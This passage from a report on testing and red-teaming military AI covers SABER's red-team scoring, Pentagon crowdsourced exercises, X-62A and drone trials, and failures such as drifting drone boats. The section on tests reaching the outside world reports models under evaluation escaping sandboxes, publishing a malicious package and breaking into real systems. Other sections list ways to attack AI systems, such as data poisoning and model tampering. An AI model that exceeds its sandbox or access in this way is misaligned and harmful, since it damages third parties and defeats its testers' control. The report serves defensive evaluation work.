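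In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured flattery. Although this was not a controlled experiment, it shows that a limited release can miss a fault that the developer is not measuring.

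The same fault could be serious in a decision aid that repeats back what a commander already believes. Overall scores would probably not reveal it. Testers could give the old and new versions the same cases and list every case that only the old version handled correctly. Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, testers would have to run each case several times to distinguish a real change from chance.

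### Whether early mistakes cause later ones

Researchers can use long tasks to test directly whether errors compound. Success falls with length even when the steps are independent, as the earlier example of a 20-step agent showed, so a decline alone does not show that one error makes the next more likely. To show that, researchers have to compare the same model on the same step, with and without earlier mistakes in its context.

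*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) made this comparison using a very simple task in which a model looks up numbers and keeps a running total, so poor planning cannot explain its failures. Models made more errors when the record in front of them already contained errors. In the terms used earlier, the errors propagate, because the model carries a wrong total forward, and also compound, because the model becomes less reliable.

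The researchers tried several remedies. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped considerably, but this works only when the task does not depend on older information. It would not suit an agent that manages supplies for a brigade, which needs to remember last week's deliveries. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem, and taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped.

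According to the summary of these results in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appeared in models of every size tested, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models worked through intermediate reasoning before answering. Many newer models reason this way by default. The finding is encouraging, but it comes from a simple task with a clear right answer at each step. The same summary cites a 2025 study in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

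Long tasks can also go wrong without any earlier mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* examines a task in which a model writes down a counter and reads it back at every step. Inserting blocks of extra text reduced the accuracy of the counter far more than the accuracy with which the model handled the current item. The paper cites other research which found that length alone lowers performance, even when the added material is blank space. An agent that reads a day's radio traffic might therefore interpret each message correctly and still lose count of the enemy vehicles mentioned. Testers who checked only how it handled single messages would miss the fault.

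Recent models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for simulated three-dimensional worlds in which one event must cause the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 when it ran inside a coding tool, scored roughly one-fifth of what they scored on short sequences. The benchmark does not separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of length or difficulty, so the decline does not show that mistakes compound. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. To learn how a military agent will perform over a long task, testers therefore need to test it with the software it will use in service, and test it again if that software changes.

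## Red-team exercises and the resources they receive

A military red team attacks the whole AI system, including its cameras, radios, stored data and operators, whereas laboratory researchers usually attack only the model. The red team must also first find a way to deliver the attack. Few teams have publicly tested whole systems this way. DARPA still calls published attacks on AI "theoretical" because nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and it considers the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems largely unknown.

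### How an exercise runs

The most detailed public plan for a military red-team exercise comes from DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme. Over two years, SABER is to build a model red team and test it on a self-driving ground vehicle and then on a rotary-wing drone.

Organisers first decide what the red team may attack. The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), allows the team to break into the vehicle's computer and alter the AI model so that the vehicle steers badly, but not to take over the steering directly. This rule keeps attention on the weaknesses that AI adds, but the results will not describe the vehicle's overall security, because a real enemy who could take over the steering would have no reason to alter the model.

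Organisers also decide how much the attackers know. White-box attackers can inspect the model's internal values. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and watch the outputs, and hidden-box attackers usually cannot do either. The call for proposals offered the SABER team no passwords, preinstalled back doors or copy of the model. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on the programme, dated the end of the same month, described a broader plan to experiment with every level of access. Comparing the levels could show an army how much an enemy would gain by capturing one of its drones.

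The attackers are allowed many methods besides printed patches. In a briefing, Bastian (2025), the Army officer who manages SABER, identified eight points where an enemy could attack the AI. An enemy could alter the landscape shown in training pictures, tamper with the sensors, corrupt their data on the way to storage, or break into the database. It could also change the model, degrade the data the model receives in use, extract information by querying it, or trigger a hidden fault with a patch. Each experiment lasts about a week. The attackers can learn from one run to the next, but they cannot consult the team that operates the vehicle.

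An exercise improves a system only if somebody acts on the results. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend that organisations record each fault, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has caused no new problems. If netting hid trucks from the reconnaissance drone's detector, for example, the retest would include trucks under the same netting, under new netting and under no netting.

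DARPA will share feedback from SABER with the developers of the vehicle and the drone, but making those systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. SABER may therefore produce better attackers without showing how much safer a system becomes after its engineers act on the feedback.

### How SABER scores its red team

Each SABER exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments. In the first, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. The team then aims to raise its score by 10%, 20% and 40% over that baseline in the next three. Bastian defines the score as

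R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The θ terms are weights that add up to one. The red team's score rises when P, T or C falls.

Suppose the ground vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 16 under attack, so P is 0.8. If T and C are both 0.5 and the three weights are equal, R is about 1.67. To raise R by 40% by lowering P alone, the team would have to slow the vehicle to below 6 kilometres an hour. But the team could reach the same target by cutting T and C to 0.24 each, without slowing the vehicle further. Cheaper and faster attacks matter to an enemy, but outsiders would need to see P, T and C separately to know whether the vehicle had become easier to stop or only cheaper to attack.

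Another problem is that the briefing lists the drone's mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack. Taken literally, this means an attack that caused more missions to fail would raise P and lower the red team's score. The formula works as intended if the organisers use the drone's success rate under attack instead.

A higher score may also have causes other than better tools. By the fourth experiment the attackers will have studied the vehicle for months. The terrain is also due to become harder, and the attackers' level of access may change. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with advanced tools and tactics assesses AI-enabled systems more effectively than one without them. DARPA could test this fairly by sending two equally experienced teams against the same vehicle and giving the new tools to only one.

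DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the earliest contracts on public record date from February 2026. If the two-year schedule began then, the ground-vehicle exercise would last until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027. No results are public so far. Participants need Secret clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the detailed results may stay secret.

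### What the crowdsourced exercises found

The Pentagon's chief AI office has tested language models more cheaply by inviting many people to look for faults. From 29 January to 27 February 2024, participants searched open-source chatbots for bias against legally protected groups. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd oversaw the exercise and that participants competed for shares of $24,000 in prizes. A second exercise on bias was to follow. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduced a later Pentagon release that mentions an exercise in spring 2024, which may be this second one.

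That release announced the results of a pilot on military medicine. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts, used fictional patient cases to test three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reported that participants produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to demographics.

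Recruiting clinicians was sensible. Majumdar and colleagues note that many red-teamers know little outside their technical field, and a security specialist might not notice that a summary had left out a dangerous drug interaction. But the total of 800 findings, about four per participant, is hard to interpret because there is no public count of how many prompts participants tried, how many findings described the same fault, or how many could have harmed a patient.

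There is also no public record of the makers fixing the problems found. The Pentagon masked the identities of the three models during the exercise to prevent bias and did not name them afterwards, so outsiders cannot check. The chief AI office planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products and to write a playbook for other parts of the department.

### Army and allied exercises

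Public documents on the US Army describe plans and needs more than results. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that unmanned ground vehicles need thorough red-teaming before the Army deploys them fully alongside soldiers. DARPA expects the Army's office for simulation and training equipment to be among the organisations that take over SABER's methods. The operational test office's pilot cases are another possible source of results. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, October 2023) lists adversarial AI and the Army's light Robotic Combat Vehicle among their subjects, but no findings from them are public.

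The Army has also held a competition for AI risk-management tools (U.S. Army, *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*). The winning tools may help future red teams, but the competition was not itself an attack on a military system.

In late 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States ran TORVICE, a trial in Australia that came closer to an attack exercise by exposing robotic vehicles to electronic, laser and navigation attacks. The governments announced the kinds of attack but not how often each one worked. Some of these attacks may not have involved a learned model, because jamming a satellite receiver can stop a vehicle whether or not it uses AI. Armed forces may well run other exercises in secret, so the short public list is a poor guide to how much red-teaming takes place.

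### One late exercise or one for each increment

In the exercises on public record, both past and planned, red teams attack models and vehicles after developers have built them. A programme that adds functions in increments could instead hold an exercise after each increment. For the reconnaissance drone, the red team would attack the detector first, then the classifier, then the tracker and finally the function that proposes targets.

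Suppose the army has 28 days on the test range, and each exercise takes three days to set up. A single exercise late in development leaves 25 days for attacks, while four week-long exercises leave 16, a reduction of more than a third. But with repeated exercises, engineers learn about a weak detector before they build a tracker that depends on it, and the red team can check their repairs in the next exercise.

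Early exercises cannot replace the one on the complete drone. Switching vehicles under a bridge may fool the tracker even if the detector and classifier work perfectly, and the red team cannot find that weakness until the tracker exists. The mistakes operators make when faced with many decoys also appear only when the whole system is in place. An army with 28 days for red-teaming might therefore do better to spend one week on the detector, which all the later functions use, and the other three weeks on the complete drone.

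Some red-teaming needs no test range. Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and give the red team work in each. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and how an opponent might exploit the proposed system. During design, it looks for ways in which components could interact badly or users could come to rely too much on the system. A few people can do this early work in a meeting room, and most of it stays useful if engineers later replace the prototype. But it depends on judgment and can't show whether a particular pattern of netting will fool a particular detector.

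Results from repeated exercises are also hard to compare. If the red team succeeds more often against the third increment than against the second, the drone may have become weaker or the team may have improved. The team can distinguish between these explanations by repeating some attacks unchanged in each exercise. If those attacks succeed more often in similar terrain and weather, that suggests the drone has become weaker.

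### Mystic Depot

Human red teams cannot attack every new commercial model within the 30 days that the January 2026 strategy memorandum allows for deploying one, but software could do part of the work. On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley for buying commercial technology, asked companies for an "evaluation harness" under the name Mystic Depot. Its partner was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

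DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes a common platform that would connect to any vendor's AI system, run tests, score the answers and keep monitoring the results. It would work on classified networks and computers with no outside connection. It would also simulate failing networks and support automated red-teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns".

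The Defense Innovation Unit also wanted tests of people working with AI. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reported that evaluators would compare human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone. This comparison might reveal the effect described earlier, in which a more accurate model makes its users perform worse.

The government asked separately for benchmarks that vendors could not easily game. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks would divide a mission into measurable tasks and use open models to set a baseline. Ordinary tests need protection from gaming as much as adversarial tests do, because if the questions leaked, a vendor could train a model to answer them without making it better at the mission.

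The value of the automated red-teaming would depend on whether it could adapt, because fixed attacks made the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested look much stronger than they were. Even if the harness revised its prompts after each answer, people would still have to invent attacks that the software lacked. The reference to prompts also suggests that the designers mainly had language models in mind, so Mystic Depot might do little to prepare a drone for an enemy that uses netting.

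Companies had until 24 March to respond. Since then there has been no public sign of a contract, a working harness or a test result.

### How to measure priority

Officials often say that adversarial testing has high priority, but the phrase means little without a measure. Four measures would allow comparison between programmes.

| Measure | What a programme would record | What is public |
|---|---|---|
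| Start | Date of the first attack, compared with the date on which engineers settled the design | SABER attacks systems that developers have already built; there are no department-wide dates |
| Resources | Red-team money and staff as a share of all testing | Some contract values, but no shares |
| Obligation | Whether a rule requires the exercise | Named attacks in operational testing; mostly advice before that |
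| Power to delay | How many releases a finding held up, and for how long | No figures |

Publicly known funding for SABER is modest, at about $12.6 million across three awards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. A listing on BidPulsar shows an award of about $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company that leads work on physical attacks, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. The full cost of SABER is probably higher, since the total leaves out the government's own team, the test ranges and any undisclosed contracts.

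For comparison, the Pentagon's chief AI office would award $40 million to small and non-traditional businesses for generative AI, according to a Pentagon announcement published by the 315th Airlift Wing. That is about three times the value of the three SABER contracts. The comparison is rough because SABER does not deal with generative AI and the two sums pay for different kinds of work. It also does not show what share of any programme's budget goes to attacking its own system.

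In 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the chief AI office, announced agreements with 79 vendors for AI testing, each worth up to $15 million. Those amounts were ceilings on future orders, and the agreements covered AI testing of every kind, so their combined maximum of nearly $1.2 billion does not show how much the department spent on red teams.

There are even fewer public figures on staffing. The medical pilot had more than 200 participants, but they were volunteers, and there is no public count of the Pentagon's full-time AI red-teamers. In early 2025, Bastian said in a briefing that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, and that the department had no test ground for their attacks. In 2023, Alexander warned that the services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate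 tests. The operational test office was then still defining its requirements for AI red teams.

The obligation to red-team is stronger late in a programme than early. The operational testing rules described earlier list several kinds of attack. The Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes a check on whether a system has been tested against adversarial attack. It recommends red-teaming or bounties only "if applicable", so a programme manager could follow the toolkit without appointing a red team.

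The power to delay a release may be the most revealing of the four measures, because it shows what happens when a finding conflicts with a schedule. There is no public record of a finding from any of these Pentagon exercises delaying a system. This may be because none did, because the exercises examined systems that were not about to enter service, or because the department keeps such decisions secret. A programme could track whether its own findings lead to delays by recording each serious finding, the official who accepted or rejected a delay, and the reason.

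### What a red team cannot establish

Red teams find faults, but they do not usually estimate how often a system will fail. They choose difficult conditions on purpose, so a drone that fails in half of a red team's runs may fail in far fewer ordinary missions. Enemies also choose difficult conditions, but they may not choose the same ones. A red team can roughly estimate the success rate of a single attack by repeating it under controlled conditions, for example by flying a drone over the same netting twenty times while systematically varying the distance and light.

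Results also depend on the team's skill. Suppose there is an even chance that the drone has a certain weakness and that, if it does, a strong team would find it 60% of the time and a weak team 20% of the time. The chance that the weakness exists falls from 50% to about 29% if the strong team finds nothing, but only to about 44% if the weak team finds nothing, even though both teams would report that the drone had passed. An army could estimate a team's skill by secretly planting known weaknesses in a test system and counting how many the team found, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

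A commander who reads only the word "passed" may therefore trust the drone more than the exercise justifies. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes a performance if nobody follows up on the findings. They also argue that most AI red teams focus too narrowly on models and neglect the people and systems around them. With the drone, a team might spend a month on the classifier and never check what tired operators do when it is wrong.

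These objections are strong against using a red-team exercise as the only test, but much weaker against including one in a wider programme, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend. Ordinary tests can estimate how often the drone fails in expected conditions, while the red team looks for conditions nobody expected. Testers can then add the red team's successful attacks to the regression tests, and units can report failures that both groups missed. Combining them costs more than using either alone, and officials still have to decide how to divide the range days between the two kinds of test.

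### When a test reaches the outside world

Adversarial testing of AI agents is itself risky, because an agent that can use networks may act outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly addressed cases in which models under evaluation had reached real systems. SC Media's commentary on the incidents, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, describes several different failures.

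Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real systems while using outside companies' test environments. In one, a model tried to solve a hacking exercise by publishing a malicious software package in a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations did not notice the activity until someone told them. These cases were very rare, but a single package can spread to many computers.

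In a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario and fixed it.

In another OpenAI case, models in an isolated internal evaluation escaped by exploiting a flaw in the software that connected them to a package registry. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Checking the settings before the test would probably have prevented the misconfiguration in the Irregular incident, but not this escape, because nobody knew about the flaw.

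The companies were testing commercial models, but a red team working on the Pentagon's planned Agent Network would face a similar difficulty. An agent for planning operations needs access to databases, messages and other software. Testers cannot see how it behaves with its normal tools if they disconnect it from everything, but if they connect it to live military systems, a successful attack might send a false order or alter real records. Realistic copies of those systems would reduce the danger, as long as they had no route to the originals and did not use real addresses.

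Attacks on training data need containment too. DARPA plans to test poisoned data in its SABER program. If that data stayed in a shared store after the exercise, engineers might later use it to train a model intended for operational use. Testers can reduce this risk by labelling every poisoned file and training only on separate copies.

Containment failures can also undermine the test results. A model that finds an answer on the open internet has not shown that it could solve the problem in isolation. The SC Media commentary recommends that buyers require evaluators to record the exact configuration of every run. If an army learned months later that its test network had been open, these records would show which exercises it had to repeat and which approvals had relied on those exercises.

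## Field trials before deployment

In a field trial, testers operate an AI-enabled system outdoors or in the air before its operational release. They encounter conditions that a simulation may leave out, such as haze, vibration, radio delays and other traffic. Each run is expensive, so most programmes manage only a few, and the organisations that run the trials usually decide which results to publish. One of the best-documented staged programmes is the American work on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that AI software can fly it.

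### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The X-62A's AI flights began under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which started in 2019 and used dogfighting (close-range combat between aircraft) as its test problem. In August 2020 several teams' AI agents flew simulated F-16s in a tournament, and the winning agent then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The programme planned to fly the agents on subscale aircraft next, but according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme team skipped that stage and went straight to the X-62A, saving a year or more.

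A small uncrewed aircraft can crash without killing a pilot. The X-62A instead carried a safety pilot who could take control from the AI. Because this limited the same danger, the team could reasonably leave out a stage, so the programme does not show that more stages are always better.

In December 2022 four teams flew their agents on the X-62A over several days, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example. In early flights, pilots noticed that the AI closed on its opponent too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the agent's training. The company reports that precision and safety improved in later tests but gives no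 figures. This is still the most direct evidence that staging helped, because pilots found a fault that simulation had missed and engineers corrected it.

The X-62A first flew against a crewed opponent, another F-16, in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a gradual build-up in which the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres before attacking and meeting the other aircraft nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. These stages made the same task harder, whereas each of the reconnaissance drone's increments adds a function.

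### Why engineers could change the software so quickly

Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they could revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. They could work this fast because the aircraft's main protections did not depend on the AI. Automatic "safety trips" disconnect the agent when the aircraft reaches set limits. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team did not change these trips. He said every test was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

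This design separates the evidence about safety from the evidence about the AI. The same safety trips protected all 21 flights, so confidence in them could build up. The agents came from several teams and kept changing, so any one agent had far fewer than 21 trials.

The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but there is no public count of how often the automatic safety cutoffs disengaged it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Pentagon did not disclose who won. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said of DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not specify whether he meant simulations or flights, and the test setup could account for the wins.

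*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A had lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air combat. The AI therefore did not have to find its opponents while it was learning to fight them.

The Air Force began to fill the first of these gaps in April 2026. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a trial in which an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026), which made the sensor pod, counted 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. Even if the agent never failed during the trial and the intercepts were independent, its true failure rate could be about one in ten. The Air Force's account mentions no jamming or decoys, so the trial apparently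 did not include an opponent trying to deceive the sensor.

Other recent flights tested methods more than combat performance. In trials of AI agents that evade missiles, engineers tested software updates within hours and loaded them at the airfield, according to Lockheed Martin (The Aviationist, 2026). Aerospace America reported that the testers mainly wanted to know whether the agents' training would carry over from simulation to flight, and that those involved agreed it had.

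*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the closest the X-62A has publicly come to adversarial testing. The aircraft was fitted with software that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a safety limit. Over a week of flights, human pilots tried to push the aircraft past its limits, and the software completed all 14 test points. However, a person was flying each time, and an AI agent might push against the limits in ways that no pilot tried.

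### How collaborative combat aircraft divide the work

Kendall said the success of the dogfighting programme contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force is testing two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The service has largely separated three functions: keeping the aircraft flying, deciding how to carry out a task ("mission autonomy"), and releasing weapons.

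| Function | Early steps | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic flight | First flights in August 2025 (YFQ-42A) and October 2025 (YFQ-44A) | Both designs in production; one YFQ-42A lost in April |
| Mission autonomy | Software from two other companies integrated on the prototypes by February 2026 | Three companies competing; one primary supplier due by summer 2027 |
| Weapons | Flights with inert missiles in 2026 | Each design has fired a live missile |

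The Air Force uses "increment" in a different sense from the one defined earlier. Its Increment 1 is a group of aircraft, and Increment 2 may consist of quite different ones, so the numbers do not refer to functions added to a single system.

A government-owned software standard lets the Air Force move mission software between aircraft. A report reposted in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES* says engineers used it to install programs by Collins and Shield AI on the two prototypes. The standard should make it easier to replace a program that performs badly. But a program tested on one aircraft may behave differently on another that turns faster or carries a different sensor, so testers would still need to check each combination of program and aircraft.

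The crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 is a useful case because the fault lay in basic flight. No one was injured. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports General Atomics' finding that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was newly designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

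Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned model caused the crash, so the crash is evidence about testing complex aircraft more than about testing AI. It also shows why engineers may need to repeat tests from a stage the aircraft has already passed. Loading or firing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and can shift its centre of gravity, so engineers who add weapons have to repeat some tests of basic flight.

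Weapons testing proceeded in stages. The YFQ-44A began carrying an inert missile in February and fired a live one at a digital target on 15 July, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from the investors' site Primary Ignition. Anduril's software received the target data and a person authorised the shot. The YFQ-42A fired its first live missile in November. Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) quotes the Air Force's explanation that the earlier inert flights had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon, and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely. A shot at a digital target can show that these connections work, but not whether the aircraft's sensors would find a real enemy. Turkey and Australia have also fired missiles from uncrewed jets of this type.

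The programme tests its aircraft in stages, but production overlaps with the testing. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reported the production decision in June, ten weeks after the crash. At that point neither design had fired a live missile, and the Air Force was about a year from choosing a primary supplier of mission software. If that software turns out to need more computing power or another sensor, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought. It accepted this risk to move faster, and it plans to have at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The next scheduled trial was the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

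### Recognising targets in new conditions

An aircraft that flies well can still misidentify objects. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the news site Defense One, reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. An experimental program for recognising missiles first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

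The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, though people often retell the story as if the Air Force had believed the program was 90% accurate. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions. If the confidence scores had been reliable, about 10 of every 100 answers would have been wrong, but about 75 were. An operator who used the scores to decide which answers to check would have skipped many of the mistakes.

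The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which of them caused the failure. Testers could have found out by changing one at a time. Simpson blamed the training data, but the Air Force did not publish the number of images. Nobody tried to deceive the program, so the result shows a gap in testing rather than a successful attack. It supports repeating recognition tests in staged programmes whenever engineers add a sensor or troops start using one from a new angle.

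In 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been trying out Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Soldiers reportedly identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate could fall below 30% in snow. That drop is larger than the one assumed earlier for the drone's classifier, from 90% to 70%.

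Without a figure for soldiers in snow, readers cannot tell how much of the fall in accuracy was due to the software and how much to the images being harder to identify. The report also omits the number of images. The figures don't show how accurate a soldier is when working with Maven, which matters more to a unit that uses both. That accuracy depends on how often the soldier and the software misjudge the same images. The corps had held repeated exercises with Maven since 2020 and could have tracked its progress in each condition, but the public figures cover only one point in time, and the software has since changed and been used in war.

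### The Marines under the box

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by Paul Scharre, recounts a test of a military detector that Phil Root, a DARPA official, described to him. Engineers spent six days training the detector to recognise people as a group of US Marines walked around. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. According to Root, all eight succeeded.

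The story of the Marines who evaded the detector is an anecdote told years later, with no published data. It does not show how often the detector found Marines who walked normally, how good it was after only six days of training, or whether a later version would have caught the Marines who evaded it. It cannot be used to estimate how often fielded detectors fail.

The challenge can show that people with no special knowledge of AI may find a weakness quickly if testers let them choose their own tactics. More walking tests would probably not have exposed this weakness, since the detector had learned from people walking. The challenge took a day and came before other functions depended on the detector, when engineers could still change its training data easily. It is therefore a good example of early adversarial testing, though nobody has reported whether the engineers used what they learned.

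### Boats that stopped and an interceptor that caught fire

Several American trials in 2025 became public because journalists obtained accounts of them. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported on setbacks at Anduril, a defence company whose Lattice software controls many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. During a US Navy exercise in May, crews were trying to launch about 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice rejected commands and stopped. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog hostile to the company, retells the episode. The idle boats were a possible hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. Four sailors criticised the company in a follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

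When a single boat cannot interpret a command, stopping is often the safest response. But when many boats stop together at sea, they can block other vessels, and somebody has to recover them, possibly at night. A trial with one boat could miss this problem, so a staged programme would need to increase the number of boats as well as the number of functions tested.

A second failure, involving different companies, occurred in July during a test off California. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes how one boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix the software. The boats came from Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the two accidents to software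 failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

Reuters also reported that the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. An L3Harris executive declined to discuss the accident but defended the safety of the company's product. The pause is one of the few public signs that a failed trial caused any delay.

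In August a ground test of Anduril's Anvil, a small drone that rams other drones, started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon, according to the Journal. The fire shows little about AI, because a fault in a motor or battery could have caused it. Two of the company's Altius drones also failed in Air Force tests in November, according to Reuters.

The U.S. Marine Corps has described Anvil very differently. In its account of a base-defence system that includes the interceptor, the Corps says teams tested improvements "under operationally realistic scenarios", and its product manager praises the system's record of detecting and deterring drones. Both accounts may be accurate, since a product can do well in one trial and start a fire in another. But a reader of official releases would think much better of the product than a reader of the newspaper. Press officers tend to publicise successful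 flights, and journalists hear about fires and collisions. Less visible failures, such as a detector mistaking a truck for a tank, may go unreported by both.

### Whether a failed trial shows that testing works

All Global News' *Anduril Autonomous Weapons* paraphrases Anduril as replying that such difficulties are inherent in developing weapons. General Atomics' president made a similar point after the YFQ-42A crash, saying that people learn more from setbacks than from successes. This is a good argument, because trials are meant to find faults before troops depend on a system, and a programme that never fails may be running easy tests. If newspapers and legislators punished every failure, managers would have a reason to avoid difficult trials.

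If a successful trial shows that the system works and a failed one shows that the testing works, no result can count against the program. After a failed trial, as after a red team's findings, engineers still have to repair the fault and repeat the test, and they should ask whether a cheaper test could have found it earlier. The YFQ-42A comes closest to this standard, because the company identified a cause and changed the software before flying again. Its engineers might still have caught the wrong weight calculation on the ground, which would have saved the aircraft. The case for the boats is weaker, because the reported failures endangered people and other vessels, and there is no public record that the faults were corrected and the test repeated.

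No public trial compares a staged programme with a similar one built all at once. The X-62A had safety pilots, a mature airframe and some of the country's best test engineers, while the boats were cheap and the Navy was trying to buy them quickly. Any of these differences could explain the results better than staging does.

The competition to supply mission software for collaborative combat aircraft could provide a better comparison. Three companies are working on the same task in two six-month rounds, though they will differ in skill and resources. If the Air Force recorded when each team added a function, when testers first attacked it, and when each fault was found, it could see whether the teams that tested earlier had fewer expensive repairs.

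## Audits, programme records and interviews with developers

Programmes rarely publish records of when they found each fault and what the repair cost, but auditors can demand them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, is the main American auditor of military spending. Its audits of military AI mostly concern staff and procedures, so the best public records of the cost of late testing come from older weapons with little or no AI.

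### The cut to the operational test office

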